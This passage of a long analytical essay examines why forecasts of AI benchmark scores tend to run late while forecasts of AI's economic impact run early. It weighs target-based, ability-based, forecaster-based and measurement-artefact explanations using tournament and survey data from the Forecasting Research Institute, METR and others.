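- **Game design.** In November Toumbourou (2026), in *Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game*, described a complete fighting game that Claude Fable 5.2 made in one go from a child's drawings. The version he had built with earlier models in June was not worth playing for more than a couple of minutes. The drawings already set out five heroes, twelve bosses and the outline of a story, which is far more guidance than Cotra's single paragraph.
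- **Logistics.** AI agents can now book venues and move money in seconds, but Konsel-Taylor (2026), in *AI can plan your dream event*, advised couples in December not to let AI make the final call. She cited a survey in which one in six travellers who had used AI recommendations had been sent to a place or activity that did not exist. She works in events and has a stake in the matter, but her complaint concerns reliability, the weakness Cotra had named.

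AI had organised at least one gathering before Cotra made her forecasts. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how four AI agents spent weeks emailing venues and writing a story, and brought 23 people together in San Francisco in June 2025, short of their goal of 100. The turnout was about the size of the birthday party in Cotra's forecasts, but her milestone also included a budget, dietary restrictions and a cake on the right theme.

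### Why easily specified tasks favour AI

Cotra's caveat about her own milestones follows from the modern version of the ability view. To make a forecast others can settle, she has to say exactly what success looks like. A developer can use the same description to grade a model's attempts in training, and an agent can use it to see how much of the task is left. Adamczewski thought this was why models could keep working on MirrorCode for so long. A couple who want "a nice wedding" can't supply such a description in advance, because they will discover some of their wishes only when they see the venue.

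Any list of well-defined milestones will therefore contain too many that AI reaches quickly. Cotra's figure of 30–50% describes tasks she could specify in a sentence or two, and progress on the rest of paid work may be slower. When the milestones came early, she did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme outcomes, such as AI taking over AI research. The same caveat applies to her comparison between abilities. An Olympiad problem is much easier to specify than a party, which may explain some of AI's lead in mathematics.

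### The gap between test and use as a missing ability

The ability view, as described so far, explains why progress differs between skills. Its defenders argue that people also expect economic effects too soon because high-scoring systems still lack an ability that real use requires and the tests don't measure.

Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. He spent more than a hundred hours trying to build language-model tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, and he rated the models five out of ten at them. His main complaint was that they did not get better. When he rejected a model's paragraph and showed it his own, its next suggestions improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first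 mistake and giving the next student written notes, which would not teach anyone to play, however good the notes were.

In another of Patel's examples, a biologist told an AI researcher that the job included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. The researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job involves many such small judgements, which change from day to day. A person learns them while working, but building a training process for each would cost more than it saved.

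Benchmarks rarely test this, because their tasks are self-contained. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, thinks a high score on GDPval shows that AI can do self-contained tasks but isn't good evidence that it can replace the people who do them.

On this account, forecasters who were too optimistic about impact misjudged which abilities a job requires. Patel admits to this mistake, saying that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. Similarly, Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected a model that could answer the very hard science questions in GPQA to change the economy far more than models scoring 50% actually did.

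Critics can object that this explanation fits almost any outcome. Whenever AI has less effect than people expected, someone can suggest another missing ability, and Patel expects to be doing so himself in 2030. The argument is testable only if its defenders name the ability in advance. Patel does this by giving even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor will, after six months, understand his preferences as well as a human editor would. If AI passes that test and video producers still hire as many editors for years afterwards, the missing ability was not the main obstacle.

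Amodei doubts that AI must learn on the job to have large economic effects. He told Patel that a coding agent can read a company's code at the start of a task, and that customers seldom complain that it has not worked there for a year. Patel replied that code is a written record of what a programmer needs to know, and that few other jobs have such a record. If Patel is right, the inability to learn on the job matters most where knowledge is unwritten, and it would delay AI much less in programming than in editing or event planning.

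### Obstacles that a perfect model would leave

Patel supports his case by citing the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that skilled and enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately, so an AI with the same abilities should be able to as well. An AI could still face some obstacles, just as an immigrant surgeon needs a licence before operating.

Amodei, who expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, gave Patel a better counterexample from his own business. Claude Code is easy to set up, yet start-ups adopt it many months before large companies do. At a large company, lawyers and security staff must approve it, and executives must justify the cost and plan how to introduce it to perhaps 3,000 developers. Start-ups and large companies can buy the same product, so a missing ability is unlikely to explain most of the delay. A large company's old software may require a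 more capable model, but the legal review takes just as long either way.

Medicine has longer delays. Amodei said COVID-19 vaccines took a year and a half to distribute, and pointed out that polio persists decades after a vaccine became available. Hospitals and driverless cars face their own rules and safety requirements. Even without such barriers, people may not use an ability. According to a talk that O'Reilly quotes, fewer than 7% of paying ChatGPT customers used its thinking models on a given day.

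The dispute is therefore about how long these obstacles last. Patel accepts that they could cause a slight slowdown. Amodei thinks trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after AI reaches the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center", and five years after at most. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay to last decades. If they are right, a forecast could be correct about ability and still predict the impact ten years too early, whereas if Amodei is right, a forecast that far off must have been wrong mainly about ability.

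People may want to keep some of the obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor write on AI as Normal Technology that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the systems. Konsel-Taylor asks who will be responsible for the damage when a booking falls through. A couple might reasonably want that to be a person even if the AI planner made no mistakes, because a caterer can still cancel.

Erdil, whose forecasts start from ability, makes a similar exception for senior managers. He expects AI to do substantial parts of their work, but sees strong social and legal reasons for people to keep the positions. So a forecast that AI will do much of a manager's work could be right while a forecast that it will replace managers is too early, even though both concern the same ability.

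## The view that the difference lies in who makes the forecasts

The forecaster view, unlike the target view and the ability view, is that the two kinds of forecast differ because different people make them. Machine-learning researchers and participants in forecasting tournaments forecast test scores, while the forecasts of real-world effects that people remember come from economists, company executives and famous scientists such as Simon and Hinton. If the first group is cautious and the second is bold, score forecasts will run late and impact forecasts will run early, even if scores and impacts are equally hard to predict.

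The groups could differ in what they know. A researcher may understand which training methods are working but never have seen how a hospital buys software, while an economist may know about such purchases but not about training methods. The groups also face different incentives. An executive who is raising money gains from a bold prediction, while an academic may lose standing by making one.

People also reason from different reference classes, the sets of past cases they treat as comparable. A researcher might compare next year's models with those of the past three years, while an economist might compare AI with electricity. Some people also make forecasts that stay closer to the current value.

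Economists fit this view badly because many of them forecast small effects. That leaves executives and scientists as the bold forecasters. To test the view, we need cases where several groups answered the same question. If the view is right, their answers should differ enough to turn a late forecast into an early one.

### Public statements and scored forecasts

How someone gives a forecast matters, as well as who they are. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which led him to wonder what the word "expert" could mean. Tetlock is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks people for probabilities and scores those probabilities against what happens.

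The institute's AI surveys use proper scoring rules, under which people do best on average by reporting what they believe. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance expects a score of 0.16 if they say 20%, but 0.65 if they say 90%.

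A wrong forecast in an interview carries no scoring penalty, and many public statements are too vague to score. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, but he gave no probability, so if unemployment stays low, he can fairly say he only called it possible.

Tallies of public statements also depend on who picks them. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions, and only the one that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four misses included Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site records the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

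Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged the executives' forecasts much more favorably. He compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Executives were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. A reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

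The two verdicts are compatible, because a hit-or-miss tally counts a prediction that was a few months early the same as one that was decades early. Todd's ranking is also relevant to the forecaster view, because it suggests that executives are bolder than tournament participants. But he was judging forecasts of AI progress, and on that subject the executives' boldness brought them closer to the truth.

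### The tournament of 2022

The fullest record of different groups answering the same questions comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. It had 169 participants. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future": superforecasters, and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war.

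By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the four AI results that occurred. Three of these concern the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

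| What happened | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave these four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so who made the forecast substantially affected the size of the error. But both groups were late, and both gave each outcome less than an even chance. The four results are also weaker evidence than four separate surprises would be, because improvements in language models lay behind all of them. A good forecaster will sometimes give a low probability to something that then happens, and one such misjudgement about language models could have distorted every forecast in the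 table.

The tournament's forecasts about green technology were early. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

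Superforecasters answered both sets of questions, and their forecasts ran late on AI and early on green technology. A general habit of caution can't explain both errors. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters on both subjects, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture.

The other two views fit this result better. Somebody has to finance and build a hydrogen plant, so its costs resemble an impact target more than a test score, and the target view would imply that forecasts of them run early. The ability view would imply the same, because the technology is physical. But the comparison is between AI and a different technology, so it is stronger evidence against the forecaster view than for either of the others.

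The experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Members of the public, whom the institute tested separately, scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

Even so, individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, which suit such rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend rule. This counts against a view that puts so much weight on who the forecaster is, since knowledge and a strong record gave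 people no measurable advantage over a rule that uses neither.

Forecasts of spending on AI give the view more support. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected spending on training to grow by 6.4–11% a year and experts by 5.7–19.5%, while Epoch AI estimated 34–91.4%. Over three years, the experts' highest rate would multiply spending by 1.7, and Epoch AI's lowest by 2.4. If Epoch AI was right, tournament participants underestimated spending as well as scores, as one would expect of a cautious group if the view is correct. However, many of the experts who answered were not AI specialists, and Epoch AI's range is also an estimate.

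### What each group expects very capable AI to do

The tournament's AI results came from tests, so they can't show how the same groups differ in their forecasts of economic effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups the same economic questions in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*: academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

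The study separates forecasts of what AI will be able to do from forecasts of the economic effects. Respondents read three scenarios for 2030 and gave each a probability. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. Respondents then forecast the economy, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one came true.

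Karger and colleagues also wrote their instructions to prevent a confusion that recurs in the dispute between Patel and Narayanan. They told respondents to count a capability only if an AI system could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as people do, and warned that rules or social norms might still delay its use. So a respondent who forecast small effects in the rapid scenario could not justify the forecast by supposing that AI would remain unreliable.

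The groups hardly differed in their expectations of AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the average probability of moderate or rapid progress as 61% among economists, 62% among AI experts, 55% among superforecasters and 59% among the public. The median forecast of annual economic growth was 2.5% in every group, somewhat above the usual forecasts from governments and private forecasters, which are typically about 2% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

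Economists did not expect much more growth in the rapid scenario. Their median forecast was 3.5% a year by 2050, and Karger and colleagues give a figure of around 4% for experts in general. The economists also expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or roughly ten million lost jobs. These are large changes, but the United States has grown at 3.5% a year before, most recently in the ten years to 2001.

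We can use these figures to estimate how much the economists' forecasts depend on their view of AI progress. They gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. If their overall forecast of 2.5% is a weighted average, growth in the other two scenarios must average about 2.3%. Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28% would then raise the overall forecast only to about 2.7%. The calculation is rough because it mixes averages with medians, but it shows that economists could accept much of what AI company leaders say about capabilities and still forecast ordinary economic growth.

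The economists' disagreement with Amodei is therefore mostly about the second step. In the rapid scenario they expected unemployment of about 6%, well below the 10–20% in his warning. They explained their forecasts largely by comparing AI with earlier technologies. Productivity gains came decades after electricity, cars and personal computers spread, and no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips. The fifth of respondents who forecast the fastest growth wrote more about scientific breakthroughs, which they thought would outweigh such obstacles.

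Karger and colleagues split the variation in experts' long-run forecasts into disagreement about how fast AI will improve and disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The second accounted for most of the variation, whereas the economist Tom Cunningham had argued that the first was the main reason people disagree about AI's economic effects. Disagreement about the effects of highly capable AI existed within every group, and the differences between groups were small by comparison.

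That finding weakens the forecaster view more than the tournament did. If executives and economists gave different growth forecasts because of their professions, AI company employees and academic economists should have given very different answers when a survey asked them the same thing. The study can't yet show whose forecasts are better, because its first outcomes arrive in 2030. Economists were also very unsure about growth in the rapid scenario, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%.

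Groups of forecasters do disagree about extreme outcomes. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 people who research AI or forecast its progress, and 10 superforecasters, whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When the question assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%, so the two groups nearly agreed about how that ability would affect AI research.

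The experts and superforecasters disagreed about the effects on society. The survey covered four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For each event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that AI progress had already accelerated threefold or tenfold. Superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention, while the experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general ability.

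METR called the results only suggestive because there were 18 participants, and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. Past accuracy can't settle which forecasters are right either, because participants' accuracy on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament was barely correlated with their estimates of long-run risks. The forecaster view is therefore best supported for the forecasts that are hardest to check.

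### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A survey taken once can't show whether a group learns from its errors. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it plans to run for at least three years. The panel has 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Panellists receive a fee for taking part and can win prizes for accuracy.

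The four kinds of expert gave very similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared the groups in pairs on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more or less AI progress. They found a significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, while chance alone would produce about 5%. The sample of each kind of expert was fairly small, so they may have missed some real differences, but the result doesn't support the idea that economists doubt AI and industry employees believe in it.

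*Introducing LEAP* compares the panel with the leaders of AI companies, where the contrast is larger. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In August 2025, Musk replied to a post predicting that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, calling its estimates "about right". The median expert on the panel forecast that the number of white-collar jobs in the United States would still grow by 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% that the recent trend implies.

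Industry employees on the panel did not share Musk's view, so working for an AI company doesn't by itself produce such forecasts. Company leaders may disagree with their staff, or they may speak more boldly in public than they would if their forecasts were scored. We can't tell which without scored forecasts from the leaders. The panel may also have missed some of the boldest employees. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered, although the published figures weight their answers more heavily to correct for this.

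Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers to most questions, and where they differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. One of the larger gaps was on driverless taxis, which provided 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States in late 2024. For 2030, the median expert forecast 20%, the public 12% and superforecasters 8%. However, superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

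### The panel's forecasts and later results

The panel's forecasts of scores have mostly been late so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a late-2025 survey that included the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

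The error looks smaller when measured in problems solved than in years. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the section then had 15 problems, and that each of the best models had solved one. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts had foreseen at most 30% of the increase from one problem to five, so their forecast was clearly late, but that finding depends on only a handful of problems.

Time horizons make a better test because the panel had a recent measurement to start from. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest time horizon that any model would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. The best figure at the start was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3.

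On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In doublings, the rise to that result was almost nine-tenths of the growth the experts had forecast for the rest of the year, and more than the public had forecast. Developers have released stronger models since, so all three forecasts are probably late, even though some panellists may have seen METR's result before they answered.

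Their longer forecasts imply that progress will slow sharply. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from 3.1 hours. If this measure doubles about twice a year, as Ho's figures suggest for tasks completed with 50% success, a model will reach eight hours around the beginning of 2027. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but forecasters who departed from a trend did not do well in the 2022 tournament.

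AI progressed even faster in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven of the most famous open questions in mathematics when the prizes began in 2000, and a 60% chance that it would do so by 2040. Mathematicians had a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, with AI's help. A 20% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens, but the panel as a whole underestimated progress on both test scores and mathematics.

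The panel's forecasts of AI's impact rose between 2025 and 2026, and the superforecasters' rose the most. In both years, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, which halved the gap between the two groups in nine months. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

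The superforecasters' caution about AI in 2022 did not last. By 2026 they expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did. They also expected AI to outperform top professionals in every non-physical occupation in 2047, while the experts expected this in 2050. A rule such as "trust the experts, because superforecasters are too cautious" would have worked on the AI questions of 2022 but failed on the time horizons of 2026, where the superforecasters were slightly more accurate.

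Most of the panel's forecasts of real-world effects have not yet resolved. The median expert expected people to use generative AI in 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and the public expected 10%. Until such questions resolve, the panel's results can show that groups forecast test scores too late, but not whether the same groups forecast real-world effects too early.

### The disputed question about rapid progress

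The panel's most prominent comparison with company leaders used a survey question that its authors at first misreported. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any software engineer. But the question was what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose that scenario as the best match.

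titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* showed that a forecast of how many people will choose an answer differs from a probability that the answer is true. A panellist might believe that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Her average forecast of the panel's vote for "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. Under the squared-error scoring that the panel used, 36% is her best answer, although she believes the chance of rapid progress is 23%.

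Nobody knows how many panellists reasoned like this. The description of the scenarios was three and a half pages long, and titotal suspected that many people just gave their own probability of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster admitted doing this. The published 23% therefore mixes answers to different questions, and titotal thought it would always need a caveat.

The institute corrected its report after discussions with titotal and Yarrow Bouchard, who had first noticed the problem. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defended the design on the grounds that the institute can check a forecast of the panel's vote in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about how fast progress was. He also said the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, which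 titotal accepted as a fair point.

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one has household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, which Bouchard considered very unlikely. Someone who expects less progress than that can only choose the slow scenario, and reading an ambitious version of "slow" may make "moderate" and "rapid" seem more plausible.

The economic effects study used three similar scenarios but asked directly for their probabilities, and its economists gave the rapid one 14%. The respondents and dates differ, so the gap between 14% and 23% does not measure the effect of the wording. It does suggest caution about small differences between groups, such as the panel's 23% and the public's 26% in the same survey, because two reasonable readings of the question can produce answers further apart than that.

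Even careful summaries can mislead readers about what a group believes. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, the company that supplied the panel's superforecasters, objected to the institute's account of a survey published in February 2026. It complained that a blog post had made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI soon beating them at forecasting, when the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in that question, but people who read only the blog post would have come away with a different impression of what superforecasters expect.

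## The view that there is no stable pattern

The pattern that the target, ability and forecaster views try to explain may come from the way people collect and compare forecasts. On this view, forecasts of both scores and impacts are sometimes too early and sometimes too late, and the familiar contrast between them depends on which forecasts people remember, how they measure the errors, what data the forecasters had and which years they look at.

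### Which forecasts people remember

People usually look up an old forecast after something has happened or a deadline has passed. For example, they quote someone who said AI would take decades to win a gold medal after a system has won one, or someone who predicted mass unemployment by a date that has passed without it.

Suppose forecasters give a 50% chance to each of ten test milestones and ten economic ones, and half of each kind happen. These forecasts are unbiased. But someone who looks only at the five test milestones AI reached and the five economic ones it missed will conclude that forecasters underestimated progress on tests and overestimated economic effects. AI has passed many tests and has not yet transformed the economy, so a collection of well-known forecasting errors will show this pattern even if forecasters have no bias.

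The same objection applies to the 2022 tournament results in the previous section. All four AI outcomes happened, and no probability is too high for an event that happened, so the average probabilities could only look too low.

Published forecasts also tend to be bold. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, one of her yearly reviews on the discussion site LessWrong, grades twelve forecasts about 2025. Nine overestimated AI, including one that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of white-collar jobs within about six months. One underestimated it, Taylor's own forecast about a word puzzle. She calls her collection a convenience sample and warns of a selection effect, because people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI.

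Some of those nine forecasts were much closer than others. One predicted that by the third quarter of 2025 there would be a model as good as OpenAI's o3 that could run in 256 GB of graphics memory. Taylor calls it false but close, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores in the fourth quarter. Another predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, when the best result was 37.2%. This score forecast ran early, so boldness alone doesn't produce the pattern. The pattern also depends on people remembering the forecasters who doubted progress on tests and those who were enthusiastic about economic effects.

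Cautious forecasts often can't be graded because they give no deadline. A reader of *2023 in AI predictions*, the first review in the series, complained that it mostly recorded people who expected human-level AI soon. Taylor replied that long timelines seemed like the default to her and so did not stand out, while people around her were making specific predictions of fast progress. She had looked for a forecast from Andrew Ng or Yann LeCun, two well-known AI researchers, that human-level AI would not arrive by a particular year, and found none.

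People can also remember a forecast because it succeeded. Collier (2026) revisited Kokotajlo's 2021 essay in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo told her that he had never been confident that every detail would happen. Readers would trust bold forecasters too much if they knew only this essay, and too little if they knew only the nine misses.

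Even a forecaster's memory of her own record may be unreliable. Cotra felt that in earlier years she had made the usual mistake of underestimating AI's test scores and overestimating its usefulness, but she writes on Planned Obsolescence that this is hard to say because she had not registered clear predictions.

### One delay on two scales

The choice of scale can make one mistake look like two. Most benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, while revenue has no such limit. Suppose the best score on a benchmark follows the curve

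S(t) = 100 / (1 + e^(−1.5t))

where t is the number of years since the score reached 50%. The score rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. Suppose also that revenue grows 4.8 times a year. That is roughly how fast the leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue grew in 2025, from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Now imagine a forecaster who gets the shape of both curves right but expects everything to happen one year later than it does.

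| Years after the midpoint | Actual score | Forecast score | Gap in points | Actual revenue (midpoint = 1) | Forecast revenue | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 18.2% | 31.8 | 1 | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 81.8% | 50.0% | 31.8 | 4.8 | 1 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 81.8% | 13.5 | 23 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 98.9% | 95.3% | 3.6 | 111 | 23 | 4.8 |

The score forecast is about 32 points too low at the midpoint but less than 4 points too low three years later, when most people would call it right. The revenue forecast is too low by a factor of 4.8 at every date. Anyone who checked both forecasts three years after the midpoint would conclude that the forecaster understood tests but not business, although the forecaster made the same mistake in both.

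Measuring the score in odds removes most of the contrast. The odds are the share of tasks solved divided by the share unsolved, so a score of 50% gives odds of 1 and 81.8% gives odds of about 4.5. On this curve the odds multiply by e^1.5, or about 4.5, every year. The late forecast's odds are therefore too low by a factor of about 4.5 at every date, which is close to the error on revenue. But real benchmarks follow such a curve only roughly. Epoch AI cites analyses suggesting that 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, are flawed, which would put the practical ceiling below 100%. The conversion to odds is least reliable near that ceiling.

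The limits on a score can also affect the direction of an error. If the best score so far is 2% and someone forecasts 10%, the forecast can be up to 90 points too low but at most 8 points too high, because the best score cannot fall. Survey organisers have good reason to choose new, hard benchmarks, which leave room for progress, so the largest errors on them are likely to be late forecasts. FrontierMath was less than two months old when OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from about 2% to 24%, about a week after Cotra registered her forecasts for 2025. A forecast near 100% has more room to be too high than too low, unless the best score is already almost as high.

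The choice of measurement scale does not explain why impact forecasts would run early, because a forecast that is a year late is still a year late whether the outcome is measured in points, odds or dollars.

### Missing and unreliable data

Forecasters of test scores can usually extend a series of past results, and in the 2022 tournament a rule that did only this beat the individual participants. For many real-world effects, the series is short, unreliable or missing. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why people forecast benchmarks better than real-world effects in 2025.

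The survey's outdated starting figure distorted even the forecasts of revenue, which sounds easy to measure. Cotra multiplied the survey's figure of about $4.5 billion for the end of 2024 to forecast about $17 billion. A friend who looked into it told her that the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Applying her multiple to that figure would have given about $24 billion, much closer to the outcome of roughly $30 billion. Many other forecasts would still have been too low with the corrected figure. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

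Public concern is harder to track. The survey used the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, which was 0.38% or 0.45% at the start, depending on the months averaged. The forecast of public attention in *AI 2027* was also too high. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the AI Futures Project wonders whether it should have picked a better measure, because AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier even though the poll shows no rise. If so, the forecast looks early partly because of the measure used.

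It is unclear whether forecasts of how much AI speeds up programmers have been too early or too late. The same update cites a METR study that found programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, and an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 with an average answer of 4 times. METR thinks its figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their own speed-up. A forecast that AI would double coding speed by spring 2026 would be too early by METR's figures and too late by Anthropic's.

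Poor data makes forecast errors larger, but it doesn't explain why forecasts of impacts in particular would run early. Good data also helps only if forecasters follow it. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, yet the AI Futures Project used a current growth rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year because it expected a slowdown soon.

### Errors that changed direction

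If forecasters expect the recent pace of progress to continue, their forecasts will be late when progress speeds up and early when it slows down. The usual pattern may therefore reflect particular years rather than a lasting habit among forecasters.

The record for 2024 seems to fit the usual pattern. *Grading my 2024 AI predictions* reviews one forecaster's predictions from that January and concludes that capabilities rose quickly while real-world impacts came more slowly than expected. The forecaster had wrongly predicted that tools such as Microsoft Copilot would make office workers 25% faster on short tasks, and that artists would protest against AI video on a scale similar to the Hollywood screenwriters' protests.

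Cotra's forecasts for 2025 erred the other way. She overestimated scores on every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue. A year later, her error on scores had changed direction again. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, at 50% success. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra forecast 24 hours because progress might have sped up. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so AI had already covered 1.3 of the 2.3 doublings she expected for the whole year.

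The 12-hour estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) notes that the test suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

The AI Futures Project went through a similar reversal. *AI 2027* had forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. The group became more cautious during 2025, and in February 2026 it put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI coding agents had improved faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months. Part of the later rise in the pace estimate to 70–90% may come from a change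 in method, because the group had dropped its old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks from the calculation.

A change of pace can explain why errors differ between years, but not easily why Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high for benchmarks and public concern and too low for revenue, since she made them all on the same day.

### Questions fixed in advance

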